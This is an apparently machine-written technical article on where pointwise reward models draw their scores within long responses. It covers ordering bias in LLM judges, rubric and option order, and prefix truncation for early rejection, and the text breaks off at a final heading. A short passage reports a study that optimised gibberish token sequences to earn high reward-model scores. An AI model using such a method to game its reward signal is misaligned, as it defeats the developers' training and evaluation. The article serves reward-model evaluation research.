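# Position effects in pointwise reward models: where in a long response the score comes from

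## How a reward model turns a long response into one number

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on human or AI preferences and then use the scores where they would otherwise need a person's judgment. Most reward models are pointwise, which means they take one prompt and one response and output one number, whether the response is a single sentence or a report of several thousand words.

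A within-response position effect is a change in the score caused by where a passage appears in the response, with the passage itself unchanged. For example, a scorer has a position effect if a wrong date lowers the score more in the second sentence than in the second to last. Published studies conflict, with some finding the preference signal in the opening of a response and others finding scorers most sensitive to the end.

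Where the score comes from matters because developers use it to select responses and to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these as the two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) gives the goal of RLHF as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. If a reward model put extra weight on one part of a response, such as the opening or the ending, best-of-N sampling would favour responses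 in which that part was good, and RLHF would push the policy towards improving that part.

### Training on preference pairs

The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human annotators or a prompted LLM supply the labels. To get from labels to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any real number, turns this into

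P(a preferred to b, given prompt x) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Training then adjusts the model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

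The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 1.31 when it trails by one, so training makes only a small correction in the first case and a much larger one in the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. The constant can differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a sound test of position effects compares versions of one response to one prompt.

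The label also covers the whole response. An annotator may have rejected an essay for one bad paragraph, but neither the preference pair nor the loss identifies that paragraph. Most refinements of the loss still apply to whole responses. Llama 2's loss, for instance, included a margin that called for a wider gap between the two responses' scores when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. Llama 3 dropped the margin after the gains from it diminished.

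"Pointwise" describes how the finished model works, whatever data it learned from. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that developers train the model to rank pairs of responses, then apply it to each prompt and response independently.

### From the last token to a score

The most common design is the scalar reward model, which some papers call a sequence classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks it into a backbone, a pooling step and a regression head. The backbone is an ordinary pretrained language model. The head is a new linear layer with a single output, which replaces the layer that normally produces next-word probabilities. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for looking inside reward models, notes that tools built for chatbots rely on an output tied to particular words, while a reward model outputs only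 a number.

Take a prompt of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a response of 2,000. The software joins them into one sequence of 2,050 tokens and runs the backbone over it. At every position the backbone computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text at that point. The head then takes the hidden state at the last position, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

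r(x, y) = h_last · W.

That sum is the score. The model doesn't use the final hidden states at the other 2,049 positions, although the computation that led to them feeds into the final hidden state at the last position.

A reward model combines information from across a response through attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. The language models usually used as backbones have causal attention, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at token 300, for example, depends only on tokens 1 to 300 and would be the same if the rest of the response were changed or removed. Only the last token has access to the whole response. This token is usually an end-of-sequence marker with no content of its own, so all the information its hidden state holds about the response comes from earlier positions.

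*You Only Judge Once* (2026) adapts the design to score several responses in one pass. It relies on this property and describes the last token as aggregating information from the entire response. The causal mask allows the last token to draw on any part of the response, but it doesn't determine how much each part will count after training.

Reading the last token alone remains the default, but there are other readouts. Encoder models, in which attention runs in both directions, commonly use a special token at the start of the sequence. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), built to judge research questions, pools the hidden states of the last 50 output tokens and passes them through a larger head. *You Only Judge Once* also tried averaging over all positions and several combinations of the first and last token.

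### No sentence has a score of its own

A scalar reward model learns from one label per comparison and gives each response a single score, with no separate scores for individual sentences. Other kinds of reward model score parts of a response. For example, a process reward model rates each step of a chain of reasoning because its developers trained it on labels for each step.

It is tempting to get around this by applying the head at earlier positions. The arithmetic works at any token, and the change from one token to the next looks like that token's contribution. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested what such readings are worth. He trained standard reward models from seven language models on a public set of preference pairs, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and measured how often the better response had the higher number, first at the last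 token and then halfway through. He also trained a modified version with two extra penalties, one pulling every intermediate number towards the final score and one keeping neighbouring numbers close together. Four of the seven models show the pattern:

| Language model | Standard, halfway | Standard, last token | Modified, halfway | Modified, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 83.9% | 63.5% | 84.2% |
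| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 90.3% | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 92.5% |

Halfway through a response, the standard models did little better than chance, and the smallest did slightly worse. Their scores also changed sharply between adjacent tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change was 9.18, so a typical change was about three points. A three-point gap between two finished responses would mean a 95% preference for the higher-scoring one. The changes still add up exactly to the final score, but this is true of any sequence of numbers, so it isn't evidence that each change measures anything.

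The first half of a response did hold useful information. The modified models had the same architecture and training pairs as the standard ones, and the best of them reached 88.9% from the first half alone. The standard models' intermediate outputs were uninformative because the training objective did not apply to them. Nikulkov also cautions that a modified model's halfway number estimates how the finished response will score, not how good the first half is.

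So "where the score comes from" needs a definition that uses only scores of whole responses. The natural one relies on intervention. Take a response y and an edit e, such as inserting a particular false sentence, and make the edit at position p. The cost of the edit there is

cost(p) = r(x, y) − r(x, y with e at p).

If the same edit lowers the score by different amounts at different positions p, the score depends on position. Any constant that the model adds for this prompt cancels in the subtraction. Much of the difficulty in testing this is finding an edit that really is the same at every position, which the definition cannot provide.

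### Scalar models and LLM judges

Measuring small penalties requires a score that can change in small steps. A scalar reward model produces such a score, so an edit that lowers it from 3.41 to 3.17 is visible. An LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to write out a score or a choice, is often much coarser. If it scores out of ten, it may give the response an 8 both before and after the same edit.

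*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found this coarseness when comparing scalar models and LLM judges on long responses. In most of its tasks, a judge had to rate one chosen response above three rejected ones. When the judges saw all the candidates together and picked the best, a 2024 version of GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.6%. When they marked each response separately, accuracy fell to 41.1% and 40.8%, mainly because they often gave the same mark to responses of similar quality and the benchmark counted a tie as a failure. The drop is therefore partly due to the scoring rule, but it still shows that a written mark can hide differences between responses.

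A judge may also write an explanation before its mark. Editing the response can then change the explanation and, through it, the mark, and random sampling can change both without any edit. A scalar model instead gets its number from the text through one fixed computation. Judges that compare two responses in a single prompt also tend to favour a response because it is shown first or second, which cannot happen when the input holds only one response.

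### Three claims about the opening

The phrase "the model grades the opening" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

- The data claim: the features that tell good responses from bad ones occur early in the data. Suppose that most rejected responses in a dataset open with a needless refusal, while the chosen ones begin to answer at once. A person could then guess most labels from the first sentence, before anyone had trained a scorer.
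- The prediction claim: the opening is enough to predict the full score. Suppose that, over a thousand responses, the score of the first quarter closely tracks the score of the whole. Perhaps the scorer rewards fluency, and fluent openings tend to belong to texts that are fluent throughout.
- The weighting claim: changing the opening moves the score more than an equal change later. Suppose that a false date in the second sentence lowers the score by 2 points. The same false date in the second to last sentence lowers it by half a point.

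Only the weighting claim describes how the scorer weighs positions, and the prediction claim can be true when the weighting claim is false. Suppose a is the quality of a response's first half and b the quality of its second half, each with a variance of 1, and the score is a + 3b, so the second half counts three times as much as the first. Good writers tend to be good throughout, so let a and b correlate at 0.9. The correlation between the first half and the full score is then (1 + 2.7) / √15.4, or about 0.94. Someone who saw only that figure might well conclude that the score came from the opening. If the score were b alone, its correlation with the first half would still be 0.9.

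In the response pairs from Nikulkov's experiment, the first halves alone often showed which response the annotators had preferred. His figures don't show how much a standard reward model's final score would change if someone rewrote the first half of a response.

Testing the weighting claim requires changing the text. Huang and colleagues inserted errors at different depths in long responses and put a matching correct or harmless statement at the same place in the version that was supposed to score higher. This controls for the effect of interrupting the text. The errors may still differ in seriousness, since a mistake near the start of an argument can undermine what follows, and a careful human reader might also penalize it more. Contrary to the idea that the opening dominates, the one scalar model they tested this way distinguished the flawed version from the sound one more reliably when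 the errors were near the end.

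## Why swapping two responses cannot bias a scorer that sees only one

The best-known position effect in automated evaluation is A/B ordering bias, which concerns the position of whole responses. Pairwise LLM judges compare two responses in one prompt, usually labelled A and B, and tend to favour one slot.

The standard test for position bias is to judge every pair twice, swapping the two responses the second time. A judge without the bias picks the same text both times, so its answer switches between A and B. A judge that answers A both times has chosen by position.

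### How large the bias is

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pairwise judges on six test sets, with the responses in one fixed order, in the reverse order, and in an order drawn at random for each pair. RRM-7B, which reasons in writing before it chooses, had the widest gap. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can pick the response that obeys checkable instructions, it was right on 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other. The last column of the table gives the gap between each judge's best and worst setting, averaged over the six test sets.

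| Judge | PPE-IFEval, order 1 | PPE-IFEval, order 2 | PPE-IFEval, random order | Average gap, six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

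RRM-7B's gap of 46.2 points means that its verdict changed with the order on at least 46.2% of the pairs. If every verdict names a winner, a judge's accuracies in the two orders sum to 100%, plus the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, minus the share it gets wrong in both. For RRM-7B the sum is 105.4%, so the share it got right in both orders was only 5.4 points larger than the share it got wrong in both. For Rubric-ARM the difference is 42.8 points. Accuracy under random order doesn't show any of this, because 51.0% is close to what a judge would score by guessing.

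Differences of a few points may be chance. Accuracy in a random order should fall between the accuracies in the two fixed orders, allowing for some noise, but for four of the five judges in the table it falls outside them. Xu and colleagues built Rubric-ARM and credit its steadiness to training that shuffled the order of the responses.

Comparing accuracies between the two orders can also miss the bias completely. Suppose the better response comes first in exactly half the pairs. A judge that always picks the first response then scores 50% in both orders, and the gap is zero. Comparing the judge's two verdicts on each pair, one from each order, avoids this. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did so for 18 judges. One, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments.

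An ordinary swap changes a response's place and its label together. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the two effects by exchanging the places, the labels, both or neither. They tested three models that return a choice or a score without writing any text. On pairs of summaries, one of them, Jev, gave a text a probability 6.1 percentage points lower when it came first, averaged over the two labels. Place hardly affected another, Clef Flash, but the label B raised a text's probability by 8.2 points on summaries and lowered it by 8.6 points on jokes. In an ordinary swap test, this label effect would have looked like a position effect.

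### What averaging the two orders leaves behind

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to a biased judge. They extend the Bradley-Terry formula with two terms:

P(first response preferred) = sigmoid(γ · (s_first − s_second) + β).

Here s is the quality of a response, γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality, and β is its preference for the first slot. If two responses are equally good, the judge picks the first with probability sigmoid(β). The net slot preference D is the probability of picking the first minus the probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8.

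An unbiased judge with a sensitivity of 1 would prefer the better response 73% of the time when the two differ in quality by one unit. The biased judge, with the same sensitivity, prefers it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, which averages to about 60%. The average no longer favours either slot, but it corresponds to a quality difference of about 0.39 instead of 1.

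Liu and colleagues show that near equal quality, averaging multiplies the apparent sensitivity by 1 − D², which is 0.36 in this example. They tested this prediction on held-out prompts. Adding the slot term to the formula raised the estimated sensitivity for 14 of the 15 judges with usable ratios, and the sizes of the changes closely followed 1 − D². Someone who ranked judges by sensitivity after averaging could therefore discard one for poor discrimination when its fault was ordering bias.

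### Why a pointwise margin only changes sign

A pointwise scorer computes r(x, a) without reading the other response, b, so b cannot affect the number. To compare the two responses, a developer subtracts one score from the other:

m(a, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Exchanging the responses gives

m(b, a) = r(x, b) − r(x, a) = −m(a, b).

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin but not its size, a property known as antisymmetry. If response a scores 3.4 and response b scores 2.4, the margin is +1 with a listed first and −1 with b listed first. The Bradley-Terry formula converts +1 into a 73% chance that the first response is better, and −1 into a 27% chance. In both orders, a has a 73% chance of being the better response.

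The formula for pairwise judges does not have this property when β is nonzero, because β stays the same when the responses swap positions. A pointwise scorer has no equivalent of β, because its input has no first or second slot.

Training cannot introduce a slot preference either, even when a biased pairwise judge supplied the labels, because the model scores each response alone and the training loss distinguishes only the chosen response from the rejected one. The judge's bias does damage the labels, though. If the labelling prompts showed the responses in random order, the labels would be noisier, and by the same arithmetic as above the reward model would tend to learn smaller gaps between good and bad responses. If the prompts always showed one language model's responses first, the labels would favour that model's style, and the reward model could learn to reward that style regardless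 of the order in which responses were later listed.

The derivation rests on conditions that a real evaluation pipeline can break.

The scorer must see one response at a time, with nothing in its input to show whether that response came first or second. Even a label could affect the score. When Agrawal and Mamidi had their three models score single texts, switching a text's label between A and B in the accompanying data changed the average score by at most 1.35 points on a 100-point scale. A pipeline can avoid this small effect by leaving the label out.

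The computation must also be deterministic, so that the same input gives the same number each time. Agrawal and Mamidi also sent unchanged requests repeatedly. Depending on the model and task, 0 to 3.2% of pairwise choices flipped, and single-text scores moved by 0 to 1.4 points on average. This noise can reverse a close comparison on the second run, but it doesn't systematically favour either slot. A pipeline that scores each response once and stores the result will be consistent even if the scorer is noisy.

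The rule for breaking ties must not depend on the order of the responses. Scalar reward models seldom produce exact ties, but judges that give whole-number marks often do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had LLM judges mark responses separately from 1 to 9. When the score was the judge's most probable mark, GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set, and Llama 3.1 8B tied on 35%. If the comparison code awarded every tie to the response listed first, swapping the responses would change the winner on 35% of Llama's pairs, even though the judge itself would have no ordering bias. The paper counted a tie as half correct, which treats both orders alike. Ties become much rarer if the score is the average of all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

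When these conditions hold, a pointwise scorer passes the A/B test on every pair, however it weighs the parts of a response. A scorer that uses only the last sentence of each response will pick the same winner in either order, and so will one that uses only the first. Perfect A/B consistency therefore doesn't show how position inside a response affects its score. The test is still worth running as a check on the software, since a failure means that one of the conditions doesn't hold.

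### When a score for one response depends on another

A scorer that gives each response its own score is pointwise only if it reads each response separately. Wang and colleagues also tested what they call pairwise scoring, in which the judge reads two texts in a single prompt and scores each one. Each score can depend on the other text and on which came first, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

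The comparison is harder to spot when Rubric-ARM supplies the reward for training a separate language model, because the optimiser receives one number per response, as it would from a scalar reward model. To produce that number, the judge compares each new response with a reference response from the same model to the same prompt, once in each order. The new response gets a reward of 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither. Xu and colleagues use both orders to limit ordering bias. A judge that always picked the first response would give every new response 0.5, and the model being trained would learn nothing from the reward.

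Response order can also affect scalar designs that score several responses in one pass, like the one in *You Only Judge Once*. If the responses are joined in a single sequence, the tokens of a later response can draw on an earlier one, unless the software blocks this. Whether order can affect a score depends on the model's input when it computes that score.

### The order of the rubric

An LLM judge that reads a single response can still be affected by the order of other parts of its prompt. Developers often include a rubric, which lists the criteria or describes what each mark means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a mark from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question. They tested whether a mark's position in the list affects how often judges choose it.

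They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. For a five-point rubric, they built ten orderings of the scores, five by rotating the list 1 to 5 and five by rotating the list 5 to 1, so each score appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that gives a response a 4 regardless of the order will therefore choose each position in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time.

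On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed within about a percentage point of 20% for both positions on every dataset. The judges all had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. Telling a judge to ignore the order made almost no difference.

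When a prompt asks for marks on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the marks. Xu and colleagues rotated the list and compared each criterion's average mark in its most and least favourable positions. The gap averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion with Qwen3.5-9B. Random variation alone would produce some gap, but the effect of position was statistically significant in 58 of their 60 tests.

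These shifts can change which response wins. For prompts with four candidate responses, the researchers compared the ranking from one fixed order of the marks with that from the average over all ten orderings. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no directional bias, yet its top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, so directional bias can't be the whole explanation. Some of the changes probably come from ties, since an average of ten marks can separate candidates that get the same whole-number mark from a single ordering.

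The antisymmetry still holds if a judge marks both responses with the rubric in the same order, because exchanging the responses only changes the sign of the margin. A judge with a strong preference for the last mark in the list will therefore pass the A/B test. Tests of within-response position must keep the rubric fixed between the original response and the edited one, or average over several orderings of it. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three different orderings brought 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orderings did, while repeating one order ten times brought 8%.

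### The order of options in the prompt

A scalar reward model's input normally has no rubric, but it does include the user's prompt, and the order of items in that prompt can affect the model's scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) showed this with five scalar reward models. Four were recent models that score well on standard tests, and one was an older encoder based on DeBERTa.

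In their multiple-choice format, the user's prompt contained a question and four options labelled A to D. The reward model scored four short responses, each giving one option's letter and text. The researchers moved the correct option through all four positions and recorded how often the correct response scored highest. If position had no effect, the model would be equally accurate at A, B, C and D.

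They report deviations of 2 to 28%, measured as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places. In their results for individual datasets, it ranges from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points. For example, accuracies of 80, 75, 65 and 60% have a standard deviation of about 8 points, close to what Skywork-Qwen-8B showed on grade-school mathematics. The DeBERTa model had the largest deviation, also on mathematics, and Skywork-Llama-8B had the smallest, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

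In this format, moving the correct option also changes the letter in the scored response, so a preference for a position may be mixed with a preference for a letter. The second format removes the letters. The prompt ends with a sentence listing the possible answers, separated by commas, and the scored response is just the answer. The correct response therefore has the same words whether the prompt lists that answer first or last. Accuracy differed between those two placements by 0 to 37.2 points across models and datasets. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer came last, while the other four tended to do better when it came first.

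Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the effect from the models' hidden states. They averaged the last token's hidden states for responses that named the option in a given place, then subtracted the average for responses that named options elsewhere. They removed the resulting direction from the hidden state before the model computed its score. On multiple-choice mathematics, this cut the DeBERTa model's deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged, at 7.6 points before and 7.7 after. In at least some reward models, then, information about an option's place in the prompt reaches the last token in a simple form and influences the score.

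The A/B derivation also holds here, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, with its options in the same order. But if a developer put two long responses into the user's prompt and had the reward model score the replies "A is better" and "B is better", the pointwise scorer would become a pairwise judge, and the order of the responses in the prompt could bias its scores.

Fein and colleagues' results show that position can affect a scalar reward model's score even though the model reads only one response. They don't show how the model treats a long response, because the options were in the prompt and the scored responses were only a few words long. The four newer models' bias toward the first option is therefore not evidence that they give extra weight to the opening of an essay.

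## Prefix truncation: scoring only the beginning

Prefix truncation is the easiest way to look for a position effect in an existing reward model. A tester scores only the beginning of a response and compares the result with the score of the whole. The rest of the response often matters even when the first fifth of each response produces almost the same ranking as the full text. The rankings can match because good openings tend to belong to good responses, and a reward model's score for a fragment may not mean much.

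### The procedure

Suppose a tester has 200 prompts, with ten responses to each.

1. Score every full response.
2. Cut each response at 10% of its tokens, then at 20%, and so on up to 90%. Score each prefix as though it were a complete response, with the same prompt and formatting.
3. At each cut, compute the correlation between prefix scores and full scores across the ten responses to one prompt, then average over the prompts.
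4. For each pair of responses to a prompt, check whether the one with the higher prefix score also has the higher full score. The share of pairs where it does is the agreement.

Both measures rise to 1 at a cut of 100%, where the prefix is the response itself.

The comparison has to stay within a prompt because the model may add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. That constant would be in both the prefix score and the full score, so pooling all 2,000 responses could inflate the correlation between the two.

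The formatting in step 2 matters too. Prefix truncation normally adds an end-of-sequence marker, so the score is read from the kind of token used in training. Nikulkov read the score at the halfway token, which in a model with causal attention gives the same number as scoring the first half without the marker. This difference may be one reason truncation studies report more informative prefix scores than his near-chance results. Another may be that he compared halfway scores with annotators' labels, while step 4 measures agreement with the model's own full-text result, even when that result is wrong.

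The test leaves the model unchanged. Training a new model on truncated responses is a different experiment, which measures what the preference data contain.

### What equal weighting predicts

A high correlation between prefix and full scores is surprising only if it exceeds what a scorer with no position effect would produce. A simple model for that baseline divides each response into n segments of equal length. It assumes that each segment's quality has variance 1, that the qualities of any two segments in a response have correlation ρ, and that the score is the unweighted average quality of the segments the scorer receives.

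The average of m segments contains m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of ρ, all divided by m². Its variance is therefore

V_m = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

Each segment in the prefix has a covariance of 1 with itself and ρ with each of the other n − 1 segments. Its covariance with the full average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, which is V_n. Averaging over the k segments of the prefix leaves this unchanged, so

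correlation(first k segments, whole) = V_n / √(V_k · V_n) = √(V_n / V_k).

With ten segments and ρ = 0.5, V_10 is 0.55 and V_2 is 0.75. The first fifth of the response then correlates with the whole at √(0.55 / 0.75), or about 0.86, even though the scorer weights every segment equally. With ρ = 0, the correlation is about 0.45, entirely because the full response contains the prefix.

| Correlation between segments (ρ) | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | First 80% |
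|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the scores are normally distributed and the two responses are independent draws, agreement equals 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.86 means that scoring the first fifth gives the same winner as scoring the full text in about 83% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.45 means about 65%.

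Scorers that weigh positions unequally can also produce a respectable curve. For example, a scorer that uses only the second half of any text would score a two-segment prefix on segment 2 and the full response on the average of segments 6 to 10. The two scores are based on entirely different text, but with ρ = 0.5 they correlate at 0.65.

In real responses, neighbouring segments probably resemble each other more than distant ones do, and the tester doesn't know ρ. The tester could estimate it from human ratings of separate segments, but a simpler check is to compare prefixes with suffixes of the same length. The derivation doesn't depend on the k segments coming first, so under equal weighting the last two segments would also correlate with the whole at 0.86.

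### Early rejection of weak responses

Most measurements of prefix scores come from attempts to reduce the compute used in best-of-N sampling. Generating a thousand full responses to keep one wastes compute if prefix scores can be used to identify the poor ones early.

In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) compare two responses to a prompt asking how to break into someone's bank account, one that opens by refusing and one that begins to explain the method. The refusal scored 2.92 after its opening tokens and 8.19 when finished, while the explanation scored −1.88 and then −0.50. They also generated 1,000 responses with Llama 3 8B, scored each with a reward model based on Mistral 7B after 256 tokens and again at the end, and report a substantial correlation between the two scores. If they had stopped every response that scored below 2.92 at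 256 tokens, they would have kept the one with the highest final score and avoided generating about 85.5% of the tokens.

That saving is a best case, because 2.92 was the winner's own partial score, and the winner isn't known until every response is finished. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't need that score. It starts with a very large batch, scores the unfinished responses whenever the processor's memory is nearly full, drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, and continues generating the rest. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to reach the reward that this method reached on one.

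The result is good evidence that the opening of a response is enough to predict its score. It provides little evidence about how the reward model weights different parts of the response, because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it. A response that opens with a refusal will usually continue to refuse, so its opening predicts its score even if the reward model gives more weight to the second half.

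The correlation also depends on which responses the tester compares. If ten responses share their first 300 tokens and then diverge, their 256-token prefixes are identical and get identical scores. Those scores can't predict differences between the full responses' scores, however heavily the model weighs the opening.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of prefixes with those of full responses on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with preference labels. The relationship between the two scores became more nearly linear as the prefix grew from a quarter of the response to three quarters. The same pattern would be expected if every part of the response counted equally, so it doesn't show whether the beginning or the end matters more. The experiments capped generated responses at 128 tokens, which makes a quarter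 of a response 32 tokens at most, so the results could be different for a long report.

Li and colleagues interpret the prefix score as an estimate of the average final score over all the ways the language model might continue. Under this interpretation, a high correlation between prefix and final scores depends on both the reward model and the language model. Their method requires early passages to score higher than the prompt alone because, they argue, early passages matter more for overall quality. They take this claim from earlier work on attacks against chatbots, and their own correlations don't test it.

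*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to mathematical reasoning with a process reward model. For one such model, scores halfway through a step predicted the finished step's score with an R² of 0.63. The paper reports that developers can discard weak candidates after 32 to 64 tokens with negligible risk, and remove 60 to 85% of the later computation.

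For two halves with equal weight, the baseline R² is V_2 / V_1, or (1 + ρ) / 2, which equals 0.63 when the correlation ρ between the halves is 0.26. A scorer with no position effect could therefore produce the 0.63 from steps whose two halves are only weakly correlated.

### What the score of a fragment means

All of this assumes that a reward model scores fragments sensibly, which its training does not guarantee. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may give any score to a partial one. The loss depends only on the scores of full responses, so it does not constrain the scores of prefixes.

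Their example is a scorer that returns zero for every prefix and the correct reward for the complete response. It fits the preference data perfectly. Its truncation curve would show zero correlation until the last token, even if the final reward depended entirely on the first sentence. A weak prefix correlation therefore doesn't prove that the opening is unimportant.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but trained networks usually score prefixes more reliably than the loss requires. The same weights score fragments and finished responses, and many fragments resemble short complete answers, so some of what the model learned will carry over. The correlations in the early-rejection studies suggest that it does. Developers who need dependable prefix scores can train for them directly, as Rashid and colleagues propose. Reward-augmented decoding, as described in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization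 of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024), takes this approach.

How well reward models trained on complete responses score partial ones seems to vary. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked the score sentence by sentence through two Llama 3 8B responses, using the reward model FsfairX. The score fluctuated widely, and the paper warns that a response with a low partial score can still finish very high. Both responses had been selected by best-of-N sampling, so their final scores were bound to be high. They show that early rejection can discard an eventual winner, but not how often it would.

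Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme measured case in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They optimised meaningless token sequences to score highly with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar reward model, then scored prefixes of these sequences at 256-token intervals. The shortest prefixes had negative mean scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The mean was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at the full 2,048. Ordinary reference answers to the same prompts averaged +17.48.

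So at seven eighths of its length a typical sequence still scored far below a normal answer, but with the last eighth added it scored far above one. A score taken at 1,792 tokens would have badly underestimated the final score. The last 256 tokens may not explain the jump on their own, because they may raise the score only when they follow the first 1,792. Scoring them by themselves would help to separate the two possibilities. The sequences are also far from normal text, and the optimisation rewarded them only at full length, so it did not push up the scores of their prefixes. The result shows that a current scalar model can behave this way, but it doesn't indicate that the model does so on an ordinary essay.

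#### Length

Many reward models give longer responses higher scores, so a prefix may score lower than the full response because it is shorter. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes scored higher on average. A claim such as "the model reaches 80% of its final score by the halfway mark" has no clear meaning, both because of this length effect and because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

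Length can also distort the correlation. A 20% prefix of a 2,000-token response has 400 tokens, while a 20% prefix of a 500-token response has 100. A model that rewards length will give the longer response a higher score in both measurements, so the two sets of scores will correlate even if the content of the opening has no effect on them. Cutting every response at 256 tokens avoids this, but responses that are already that short or shorter stay whole, so their prefix scores equal their full scores.

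The problem is more serious in some models than in others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) split the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better response was longer or shorter. It also tested a simple correction that subtracts 0.001 points per character.

| Reward model | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
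|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% |
| GRM (2B) | 89.94% | 89.34% |
| GRM (2B) with length penalty | 88.14% | 90.99% |

Most of FsfairX's large gap between the columns probably comes from the model and not from pairs with a longer winner being easier, because GRM judged the same pairs and has almost no gap. The penalty roughly halves FsfairX's gap, but it gives GRM a small gap in the other direction. A tester therefore has to measure a model's length bias before correcting for it. FsfairX is also the model whose partial scores fluctuated in *TreeBoN*, although length bias alone would make them rise steadily.

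#### Missing endings

A response cut at 40% usually stops mid-sentence and never reaches its conclusion. A reward model may penalise both faults, and the size of the penalty will vary with how obvious the cut is. A ten-item list that stops after the third item is clearly incomplete, while a chatty answer may happen to break off at a natural pause. This variation adds noise to the prefix scores that is unrelated to the quality of the opening, which lowers the correlation.

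### Better cuts and a common closing

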